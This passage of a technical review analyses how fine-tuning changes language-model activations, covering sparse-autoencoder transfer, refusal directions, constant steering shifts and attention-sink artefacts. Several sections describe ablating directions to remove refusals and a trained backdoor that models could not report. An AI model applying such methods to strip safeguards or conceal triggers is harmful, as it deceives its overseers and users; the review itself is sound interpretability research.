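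Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on web text for six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. Every SAE had 65,536 latents and kept the 100 highest scores per token. The change of text mattered more than the fine-tuning. Switching from web text to chat text increased the variance the SAEs left unexplained by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite having a quarter as much training data. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. Such data might also help explain why Zhu and colleagues could bring out reflection in pretrained Qwen models.

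Transfer would be unsurprising if the two models had nearly identical activations. To rule this out, the researchers selected tokens on which the activations had a cosine below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total, and computed an explained ratio:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}\big(h_{\text{chat}},\, \text{SAE}(h_{\text{chat}})\big)}{\text{MSE}\big(h_{\text{chat}},\, h_{\text{base}}\big)}$$

The SAE's error on the chat activation, relative to the distance between the two models' activations, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents per model, the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them.

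The explained ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than 20% of their squared length, so any SAE with an error below 20% automatically gets a ratio below 1. A ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 also means that the part the SAE missed was 30% to 70% as large as the whole change between the models, and that part could easily contain new directions. The low overlap may also exaggerate the change, as thresholds may have done in Chopra's comparison of latents.

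#### Refusal in Gemma 2 2B

The case study on refusal is more convincing because it tests causation. Galichin and colleagues computed the refusal direction of the Gemma 2 2B chat model at layer 15 by difference of means. They ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more active each was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. From each ranking, they took the top 64 latents and found the weighted sum of their directions, with no negative weights, that came closest to the refusal direction.

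| | Latents chosen on the chat model | Latents chosen on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of safe answers to harmful prompts after ablation | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

All the interventions were on the chat model, which answered every harmful prompt safely before ablation. Ablating the reconstruction from the chat ranking worked as well as ablating the refusal direction. Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared in both rankings. Galichin and colleagues infer that instruction tuning made a different set of existing features respond to harmful requests.

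The cosines are well above chance, since the best combination of 64 random vectors in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.17. But a cosine of 0.51 accounts for just 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The other 74% might include something new, even if the model can be made to comply without changing that part.

The comparison between rankings also has a confound. The chat model received each request in its chat template, and the activation came from the template's last token. The base model received the request followed by a line break, and the activation came from the line break. Some of the difference between the two sets of latents may therefore come from the formatting. Running the base model on the chat template would separate the effect of formatting from that of training. The claim that training repurposed existing concepts is also hard to assess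 without knowing which concepts the 64 latents represent.

### What a base dictionary can miss

An SAE trained on a base model can describe a fine-tuned model only in terms of the base model's latents. A new direction would appear as a mixture of those latents or as reconstruction error, so base SAEs are a poor tool for showing that fine-tuning adds no new directions. Crosscoders can learn latents specific to one of the two models.

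*SAEs are Highly Dataset Dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda, 2024) compares two SAEs trained on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using web text and the other using chat text. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat-text SAE. An SAE can therefore lack a concept that the model clearly has. But an SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text. The base model's activations must therefore already vary along a similar direction when it reads conversations. This is good evidence for reuse, although it comes from one very small model, and Qwen may be a favourable case if its base models have seen many conversations.

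A base dictionary is also an incomplete list of the base model's concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only about 30% of their features. A chat-model direction missing from one dictionary may well appear in another trained on the same base model.

Averages can also hide rare features. Suppose fine-tuning creates a feature that is active on one token in a thousand and accounts for 20% of the variance on those tokens. Missing it entirely would raise the average unexplained variance by only 0.02 percentage points, far less than the changes Galichin and colleagues measured. Many behaviours of interest, such as refusing a particular kind of request, could be this rare in ordinary text.

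In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which shares several authors with *Feature Drift*, SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in artificial data with 3,200 known features. However, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The design that Galichin and colleagues use did best, at 43%. An SAE with its directions fixed at random values still explained 58% of the variance in real activations, so part of a base SAE's success on a chat model may reflect the flexibility of a large dictionary. Testing an SAE with random directions on the same chat activations would show how large that part is.

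Supporters of the reuse view can reply that their best evidence does not depend on average reconstruction. The refusal case study used base latents to control a specific behaviour, and the backtracking experiment did not use a dictionary.

### Directions found on the fine-tuned model's text

The backtracking experiment has a different weakness, because the distilled model wrote all the traces. The base-derived vector therefore came from running the base model on text it would hardly ever have written. The vector might represent features of the distilled model's style, such as wording or position in the trace, instead of a concept the base model uses elsewhere. The same concern applies to Zhu and colleagues' 18.6%, since a good text predictor should sometimes continue a reasoning trace in the same style.

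The controls partly answer this objection, because vectors from other kinds of sentence in the same traces had much less effect. The general style of the traces therefore cannot be the whole explanation. If a base model with no reasoning training can recognise the moments before a change of approach, it also has a representation of them, whoever wrote the text. This would show that the base model can compute the distinction when it reads such traces, but not that pretraining gave it a general concept of doubt or error. One could test for the general concept by computing the vector from the base model's activations on human-written text in which people change their minds, and checking whether it makes the distilled model backtrack.

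## The view that fine-tuning mostly adds a constant shift

On the third view, narrow fine-tuning works mainly by adding nearly the same vector to every activation, whatever the input. The vector pushes the model toward a general concept, such as caution or baking. Activating an existing direction all the time is simpler than learning which inputs should activate it.

The best argument for this view is that a model trained on a narrow dataset gains nothing by learning when to apply the shift, because the data contain no examples where it shouldn't apply. All the examples share something, such as a topic or a preference for risk, and the model can lower its loss on each of them by representing that shared element on every input. Training can also find a constant update easily, since activations share a large mean. If the view is right, it would explain why narrow training sometimes changes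 a model's behaviour on prompts that are nothing like the training data.

### Out-of-context reasoning

In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model uses information that its training examples jointly imply but never state. Wang and colleagues studied four tasks of this kind in Gemma 3 12B.

| Task | Training examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Choices in which the model always takes the risky option, or always the safe one | Describing its own attitude to risk |
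| Locations | Distances and directions between other cities and one with a codename, such as "City 12345" | Naming the city and answering questions about it |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a Python function with a codename | Describing the function in words and code |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if a trigger is present, safe choices otherwise | Reporting that it has a backdoor |

They trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the MLPs, either in all layers or in just one. On the risk task, an adapter at layer 22 alone did as well as adapters in every layer. On the functions and locations tasks, adapters in every layer had negligible test accuracy. The best single-layer adapters did better, probably because they overfitted less.

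Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors that the adapters added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. For the three tasks without a backdoor, nearly all the pairwise cosines among these 40 vectors had an absolute value close to 1. A rank-64 adapter can write in up to 64 directions, so its rank did not force this alignment.

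A constant shift would also have to keep the same sign and length from token to token, and absolute cosines don't measure either. Wang and colleagues describe the adapter as adding the vector conditionally, and they left out the earliest tokens because the vectors there were sometimes much longer.

A more direct test is to replace the adapter with a constant vector. Wang and colleagues extracted one in two ways, as the first principal component of the adapter's outputs and as the average of those outputs after scaling each to length 1. On the function $3x + 2$, both vectors produced out-of-context reasoning when added in early layers, but they generalised somewhat worse than the adapter and varied more between runs. So the constant part accounts for much, but not all, of the adapter's effect on this task.

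The researchers also trained steering vectors from scratch, without the adapter. On the three tasks without a backdoor, these matched or beat LoRA on the test. But the vectors for locations and functions were constant only in that the same vector was added every time the codename appeared, and only at its tokens. This is more like giving a word a meaning than pushing the whole model toward a concept. The risk vector was added at the last token before the model's answer, whatever the prompt, so it better fits the view that fine-tuning adds a constant shift.

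The risk task is also the only one where the vector was readable. For the model trained to be safe, applying the logit lens to the layer-22 vector gave words for "lowering", "reduction" and "cautious" in several languages, along with "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo gave fragments with no apparent connection to the city.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the relevant concept, and that training finds a vector that steers toward it. But for locations and functions, they found that the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious candidate for such a vector, the mean activation for the real name ("London") minus that for the codename. Vectors from different random seeds also had low cosine similarity with one another.

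These low cosines don't rule out a shared concept direction. If each trained vector had 30% of its length along one effective direction and the rest in unrelated directions, two of them would have a cosine of only $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. One could test this by projecting the shared part out of each vector and checking whether the vector still works. Until someone runs that test, the evidence that a constant vector is sufficient is stronger than the evidence about which concept it represents.

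### Conditional behaviour from a constant vector

The backdoor task looks like a counterexample to the view, since the model has to behave differently when the trigger is present. Yet a single vector, always added at the last token, learned it almost perfectly. Validation accuracy on new examples was about 1.0. (Both the vector and LoRA failed the out-of-context test, in which the model had to report the backdoor, and scored below the untrained model.)

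The likely explanation involves attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and copies information from the positions that match best. Suppose training adds $v$ to the activation $h$ at the last position, and an earlier token has the activation $h_j$. Leaving out normalisation, the match between them becomes

$$(W_Q(h+v))^\top W_K h_j = (W_Q h)^\top W_K h_j + (W_Q v)^\top W_K h_j$$

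where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. The vector $v$ is the same on every input, but the last term also depends on $h_j$. If it is large only for the trigger, the head will look for the trigger and copy information from it when it is there. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by copying the base model's queries at the last token into the steered model. When they did this in all layers, the backdoor stopped working. They call the evidence preliminary.

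Even a vector added after the last attention and MLP modules can have selective effects. If the vector raises a token's logit by $b$ relative to the others, the softmax function, which converts logits to probabilities, multiplies that token's odds by $e^b$. With $b = 3$, a token with a probability of 0.001 rises to about 0.02, while a token at 0.3 rises to about 0.9. The same vector therefore makes the token likely only in contexts where the model already gave it a substantial probability.

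As in the three-dimensional example, selective behaviour can result from a constant shift. For the backdoor, this requires that the base model's attention heads can already distinguish the trigger from other text.

### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues examined an adapter's output at one layer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for a constant shift in whole models, without using the training data. They collected 33 models fine-tuned from seven existing ones of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents that asserted a false fact, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and six on a game in which the model hides a word and gives hints. The last was trained on number sequences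 that gave it a preference for cats.

For each model, they ran 10,000 texts from a general web corpus through the versions before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the activation differences at the middle layer separately for each of the first five token positions, which gives five vectors $\bar\delta_j$ per model. The texts have nothing to do with cakes or cats, so any trace of the fine-tuning topic in $\bar\delta_j$ must come from a shift that also occurs on unrelated text.

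An average doesn't show that the individual differences are alike. Measuring at the first few tokens also favours the view somewhat. Some models start every text with the same special token, so the difference there is always identical, and the next few tokens have little context to make the difference vary. But Minder and colleagues also checked positions up to 128 and found that later positions generally contained less information about the training topic, but still some.

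#### Patchscope and steering

They read the vectors with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which usually gave clearer results. Patchscope uses the model itself to translate a vector into words. The prompt repeats several tokens in pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with $\lambda\bar\delta_j$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and the model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the vector represents. Unlike the logit lens, Patchscope doesn't need the vector to be in the last layer's format, because the vector still passes through the remaining layers.

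Patchscope's output depends on the example tokens and on the strength $\lambda$. Minder and colleagues therefore used three prompts and kept only tokens that ranked high in all of them. They used a language model to select the $\lambda$ that gave the most coherent list. For the cat model, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and for a model trained on risky financial advice, it included "stocks", "options" and "investments". At the best position, a second language model, given the training objective, classified 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens as relevant. Average activations from either version of the model gave far fewer relevant tokens.

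The steering test adds a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". Across the models, steered answers were much closer to the training data than unsteered ones, as measured by the cosine similarity of text embeddings. Because the test strengthens a shift that the fine-tuned model already has, it shows what the shift represents, but not whether the shift alone would give the original model the new behaviour.

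#### The interpretability agent

Researchers who already know what a model was trained on can easily read too much into a list of tokens. Minder and colleagues therefore asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had trained on, using the Patchscope and logit lens results along with steered and unsteered answers. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. Another language model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually required the rough topic, and 4 or more required specific details. Control agents saw only ordinary answers and could ask questions.

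| Agent | Prompts allowed | Models with grade 2 or more | Models with grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent usually found the topic but missed the details, as one would expect if the shift represents a general concept and the details depend on the input. In a harder test on ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model, so that the difference included all of the chat training as well. The agent's grades hardly changed. Training all the weights left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA did, so the trace is not a side effect of LoRA.

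### Is the shift overfitting?

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting to uniform data. If so, removing it should make the model worse on its training data and better on other text. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the base activation:

$$\tilde h = P h_{\text{base}} + (I - P) h_{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

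They tested this on small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models trained on three of the false facts. Prediction error on the training documents rose in all three models. On ordinary web text, it fell for Qwen and Llama but rose slightly for Gemma. The rise for Gemma was about as large as when they replaced other directions, probably because the two versions of Gemma differed so much that any replacement did some damage. As a control, they used differences between random pairs of base-model activations, which had effects near zero in Qwen and Llama.

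This fits the overfitting explanation well, but it doesn't test for a constant shift alone. The replacement undoes everything that training changed along $\bar\delta$, including any part that varied with the input. Subtracting $\bar\delta$ would leave that part in place.

#### Mixing in unrelated data

If uniform data cause the shift, varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents about a false fact with between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even the smallest addition substantially reduced the trace. With equal numbers of documents and web texts, the agent's average grade was no longer above 2. With twice as many web texts as documents, steering had almost no effect on similarity to the training data.

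They also measured how well the models had learned the false facts, using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of true and false accounts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the trace but also weakened the model's belief in the false fact. Belief weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a strong constant shift doesn't seem necessary for learning the fact, at least in those two models. Instead, narrow training seems to produce the shift alongside the specific knowledge. Similarly, adding ordinary conversations to the bad-advice data weakened the trace, but most of the misaligned behaviour remained.

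The mixture doesn't remove the shift altogether. In the models with the most web text, removing the remaining shift still had about half the original effect on the training documents. The researchers also tried to prevent the shift by projecting the five average differences out of the activations during training, but this worked less well, and a substantial trace still appeared. One explanation is that training can achieve a similar effect along other directions, much as Wang and colleagues found dissimilar vectors that all worked when they used different seeds.

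### Broad chat training

If a constant shift comes from uniform training data, chat training should produce a weaker shift, or at least one without a topic, because it covers thousands of topics. Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B and found no clear trace with either the token test or the steering test. The only exception was one position in Qwen, where seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition" counted as relevant, but it is unclear whether they were related to chat training.

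The experiments also included an intermediate case, a model that reads both images and text, in versions fine-tuned on biomedical, food or satellite images. The training examples were less alike than in the narrow datasets, and the trace was almost gone, which suggests that its strength depends on how similar the training examples are. Even with so weak a trace, an agent that saw only the activation differences described the training better than one that could send 50 prompts, although neither could send images.

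This is good evidence that broad training leaves no readable topic. It is weaker evidence that broad training adds no constant shift, because the tests check for words and text that resemble the training data. A shift toward replying as an assistant might have no characteristic vocabulary, and it might be hard to detect by steering a chat model that already replies that way. Nakamura's counts for instruction-tuned models imply a large mean difference, but they came from harmful requests in the chat format, so the mean could be specific to such requests. Measuring how much of the variation is due to the mean, across varied text and formats, would settle whether chat training adds a constant shift to all inputs.

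### Reasoning from constant vectors

Another way to test how much a constant shift can do is to train only that shift. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of four models and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, which the model added at every token of every input. For comparison, they also trained all the weights and, separately, rank-4 LoRA adapters. The table gives accuracy (in percent) when the training and test problems came from the same collection.

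| Problems | Model | Untrained | All weights | Vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
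| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

In every case, the vectors recovered at least 80% of the gain from training all the weights, and in one case they recovered more than 100%. LoRA beat the vectors by 2 to 6 points in the three models without instruction tuning. Since an adapter can vary what it adds from token to token, this gap suggests that some of the improvement depends on the input. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, LoRA closed less than half of the remaining gap to full training, although Sinii and colleagues write that it always closes that gap.

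The size of the gains overstates how much reasoning the vectors added. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.6% on school mathematics, which can't reflect its real ability. The reward required the answer to be inside a particular formatting command, so the model probably failed mostly on format, and a vector can easily learn a constant push toward a format.

A follow-up on larger models, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), provides more direct evidence of this. Adding vectors in all layers raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 43.8% for full training, and from 11.7% to 25.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 26.4%. The starting scores come from sampling each token at random according to its probability. When the untrained models took the most probable token each time, they scored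 24.8% and 21.5%. For Llama, that change alone gives two-thirds of the gain from full training.

They also trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen, the last-layer vector closed about half the gap to full training, mainly by making the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no vector, gave about 75% of that improvement. Vectors in middle layers did better, reaching about 40%, but how they work is less clear.

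Sinii and colleagues take the success of the vectors as evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies abilities the base model already has. That seems reasonable for the vectors, because the frozen layers do all the computation. The experiments show that a constant shift can produce most of the gain, but ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains all the weights, may reach similar accuracy in a different way. Wang and colleagues' analysis of adapters is better evidence on this point, because they examined what the trained weights did.

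#### Where constant vectors fail

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the limits more systematically in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, using five models on mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, then trained one vector per layer to make the frozen original model imitate it. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* reports a similar result for image generation and found no advantage for a LoRA of the same size over steering vectors.

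When the teachers had not been trained by reinforcement learning, the vectors did much worse, and some runs collapsed. When the gap between the teacher's and student's outputs was larger, training all the weights worked best, followed by LoRA and then vectors. This matches the contrast that Venhoff and colleagues found between reinforcement learning and distillation. Cai and colleagues suggest that a larger gap requires corrections that depend more on the input.

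A constant vector doesn't stay constant as it passes through the model. When Sinii and colleagues added a vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the resulting changes at the next layer had an average cosine of at least 0.8 with their mean. The cosine fell in later layers but stayed above 0.3. An activation difference that varies between inputs at layer 20 may therefore come from a constant shift at layer 5.

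Vectors near the output have few layers left to turn them into varied effects, and there Cai and colleagues found that fixed vectors did poorly while LoRA still worked. To find out what was missing, they kept a single direction $B$ but let its strength depend on the activation:

$$h' = h + B\,\sigma(Ah)$$

Here $A$ is a single row, so $\sigma(Ah)$ is one number between 0 and 1. This improved results at all four late layers tested. A control with as many parameters but a constant strength did not reproduce the improvement. In late layers, the learned strengths were mostly close to 0 or 1, so the direction was on for some tokens and off for others.

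## Does the largest component represent a concept?

The three views differ on where a dominant component of the activation difference comes from, but they share the assumption that it represents something the model learned. It might instead come from the format of the prompts, from a shift that every input shares, or from a few tokens with extreme activations. The component's size doesn't show which explanation is correct.

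### The chat-template confound

Chat models normally receive requests in a chat template, which adds markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Base models are not trained on these markers, so researchers usually give them plain text. Nakamura points out that the difference between the two models' activations then combines the effects of training and formatting.

To separate the two, Nakamura recorded the last prompt token's activations for a base model and its instruction-tuned version in both formats, and built four matrices from them. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the prompts were 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions. The table gives the number of components needed for 95% of the uncentred variation on the harmful requests, averaged over layers. In the last row, $\bar\delta_{\text{control}}$ is the mean template-controlled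 difference on the harmless questions.

| Matrix | Entry for each input | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $h_{\text{ft}}(x_{\text{chat}}) - h_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{raw}})$ | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Template-controlled | $h_{\text{ft}}(x_{\text{chat}}) - h_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{chat}})$ | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Within the fine-tuned model | $h_{\text{ft}}(x_{\text{chat}}) - h_{\text{ft}}(x_{\text{raw}})$ | 54 | 60 | 40 |
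| Control-subtracted | $h_{\text{ft}}(x_{\text{chat}}) - h_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{chat}}) - \bar\delta_{\text{control}}$ | 41 | 43 | 59 |

The mismatch in formatting inflates the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen. Part of the reason is probably that a chat prompt always ends with the same template token, while a plain request can end with any word. The naive matrix therefore compares activations at different tokens, and the variety of last words adds components unrelated to training.

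Matching the template removes this problem but introduces another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The base activations subtracted in the template-controlled matrix come from a model in roughly this situation, so some of the difference may reflect the base model's response to unfamiliar markers. The difference between the two models on plain text, $h_{\text{ft}}(x_{\text{raw}}) - h_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{raw}})$, would be a useful check. Nakamura recorded the activations needed to compute this difference but doesn't report it.

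A component that comes from the template can still be meaningful. *As a Language Model* (2026) compares models with and without the template. It links the template's effect on how a model refers to itself with a direction that can steer the model. But it would be a mistake to call such a component a safety direction just because it appeared on harmful prompts.

Contrasts unrelated to safety also have a low effective rank. Nakamura repeated the count for English against French and for questions against statements. These needed about 31 to 37 components in Llama and Gemma, compared with 12 and 17 for harmful requests. Effective rank is also a poor indicator of robustness. In a small artificial network with a built-in safety rule, two training runs produced changes with the same effective rank. After Nakamura removed the top 40 of 128 directions, one network still followed the rule every time,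 while the other followed it only 10% of the time.

### Recovering the refusal direction

Nakamura next compared the largest component of each matrix with the fine-tuned model's refusal direction, computed as a difference of means. The table gives absolute cosine similarities, averaged over layers.

| Matrix | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Template-controlled | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
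| Control-subtracted | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Nakamura concludes that template control corrects the rank, while subtracting the control shift recovers the direction. But the agreement in the last row is partly built in. Let $\mathbf{r}_{\text{ft}}$ be the fine-tuned model's mean activation on harmful requests minus its mean on harmless questions, which is the refusal direction before scaling. Let $\mathbf{r}_{\text{base}}$ be the same contrast in the base model. The mean of the control-subtracted matrix is

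$$\big(\bar h_{\text{ft}}^{\text{harm}} - \bar h_{\text{base}}^{\text{harm}}\big) - \big(\bar h_{\text{ft}}^{\text{control}} - \bar h_{\text{base}}^{\text{control}}\big) = \mathbf{r}_{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{base}}$$

The first component of an uncentred SVD tends to lie close to the mean. The test therefore compares $\mathbf{r}_{\text{ft}}$ with something close to $\mathbf{r}_{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{base}}$, and the two will agree whenever the base model's contrast is short compared with the fine-tuned model's. Even if the two contrasts were equally long and perpendicular, the cosine between $\mathbf{r}_{\text{ft}}$ and $\mathbf{r}_{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{base}}$ would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Both vectors also come from the same two sets of prompts, so any accidental difference between the sets, such as one using commands and the other questions, can affect both vectors.

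The earlier three-dimensional example shows the same rise. The fine-tuned contrast there is $(2,1,0)$, and every input with the concept changes by $(0,1,3)$. The cosine between these two vectors is 0.14. Subtracting the control shift $(0,0,3)$ from the change leaves $(0,1,0)$, and the cosine with the contrast rises to 0.45. This is close to the rise in Qwen, although the example does not involve refusal.

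The test could still have failed. If training had not changed the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, the mean would have been zero, and if it had changed the representation of each harmful prompt differently, the first component would have been far from the mean. The high cosines for Llama and Gemma therefore suggest that chat training changed this contrast substantially and in a fairly consistent direction. They don't show that the direction is new, because strengthening an existing contrast would give the same result.

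The low cosines in the second row are more informative because they don't follow from the algebra. In the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, one component accounts for at least 80% of the uncentred variation in the template-controlled matrix. A cosine of 0.34 with the refusal direction means only about 11% of that component's squared length lies along that direction. The rest seems to be mostly a shift that also occurs on harmless questions, the large mean that centring removes. For these chat models, the largest component on harmful requests is mainly a general effect of chat training or of the template, and the refusal direction appears only after that effect is subtracted.

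### The first token

Minder and colleagues first noticed the traces of narrow fine-tuning in a PCA of activation differences on unrelated text. One direction dominated, largely because the difference at the first token had an enormous norm (length).

The first token has this effect because many attention heads use it as a resting place, called an attention sink, when they have nothing useful to copy. Its activation becomes far longer than the others. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that its norm jumped by factors of a thousand or more in the middle layers of several models. They also proved that one such token is enough to create a dominant component. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's row in a matrix, $R$ the total squared length of the other rows, and $\alpha$ the share of $R$ that lies along the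 first token's direction. Then the largest singular value satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The square of the largest singular value is the largest sum of squared projections of the rows onto any single direction. The first token's direction gives a sum of $M + \alpha R$, so the squared singular value is at least that large.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues apply the bound to the activations of a single model, but it holds for any matrix, including one of activation differences. The first token's difference can be large even if training changes its activation by only a small percentage. If that activation is 1,000 times as long as a typical one and changes by 1%, the difference is ten times as long as a typical activation.

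Suppose each text has 100 tokens, and the difference at the first token is the same vector in every text. Suppose the differences at the other tokens are a thirtieth as long, perpendicular to that vector, and average to zero. The largest component then accounts for $900/(900+99)$, or 90%, of the variation, although it describes only one token in a hundred and is identical for every text. Centring hardly changes this, because the average difference over all tokens is only a hundredth of the first token's.

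Dropping the first token often fixes this, but not always. Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance in single models' activations the first principal component accounted for, before and after they excluded the first token:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% |
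| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Excluding the other special tokens as well reduced the share in Gemma to 15%. In Qwen, extreme activations evidently occur at other positions too. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that extreme activations in Qwen3-4B, which has no dedicated start token, pointed in nearly the same direction for different inputs and stayed stable across later layers. A component like this can look very consistent without reflecting anything in the text.

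This may also help explain why one component dominated the change at layer 7 but not at layer 22 in Chopra's experiments on Gemma 3 1B. Delisle and Tan tested SAEs on a model of the same size, excluding start markers. At layer 7, the share of variance that the SAEs left unexplained was about 2.1 times as high outside the first principal component as overall. At layer 22, it was about 1.35 times as high. In their approximation, this ratio is $1/(1-w_1)$, where $w_1$ is the component's share of the activation variance. That implies a share of roughly one half at layer 7 and one quarter at layer 22, without any comparison between models. So the concentration Chopra found in early layers may partly reflect how the activations were already distributed. Repeating the analysis without the tokens with the longest activations would test this.

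Using one late token per prompt, as Nakamura's study does, avoids the simplest form of the first-token effect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages separately at each position, which also keeps the first token from dominating the rest.

### Variance order and causal order

A component may be the largest for uninteresting reasons and still affect behaviour, so Nakamura also ablated the top template-controlled components from the fine-tuned models' activations in a band of middle layers and counted refusals on 100 new harmful requests. Without ablation, Llama refused 97% of the requests and Qwen 96%.

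| Components ablated | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, top components | 85% | 80% | 92% | 66% | 10% | 3% |
| Llama, random directions | 97% | 94% | 93% | 96% | 87% | 95% |
| Qwen, top components | 92% | 54% | 24% | 6% | 1% | 1% |

In Gemma, ablating the first component alone nearly eliminated refusals. In Llama, ranking the components by variance gives a different order than ranking them by causal effect. Ablating five components left more refusals than ablating three, and most of the drop in refusals came between the tenth and twentieth components, which account for very little of the variance.

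The Gemma result seems odd because that component had an average cosine of only 0.39 with the refusal direction. Refusal may depend on a general shift toward behaving as an assistant, which would fit the constant-shift view. Alternatively, the ablation may have damaged the model more broadly. Nakamura detected refusals by searching for 15 keywords, so a model that wrote nonsense would count as not refusing. A language model checked 150 of the Llama outputs and agreed with the keyword labels, but the paper describes no such check for Gemma or Qwen.

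Random directions are also a weak control for this kind of damage. Delisle and Tan replaced the first principal component of the activations with its average value in the base versions of the same three models. Prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama, from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen and from 2.76 to 3.09 in Gemma. Removing a random direction hardly changed the loss. The component held almost no information about the text. It explained at most 1.4% of the variation in how common a token was, while the full activation explained more than 90%. In Llama, setting the component to its average value at each position returned the loss to its original level, so the model needed the component only to tell positions apart.

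Causal importance is therefore not enough to show that a component represents a concept. A better control would be to ablate directions that account for as much of the activations as the tested component, and to check that the model still writes normal text.

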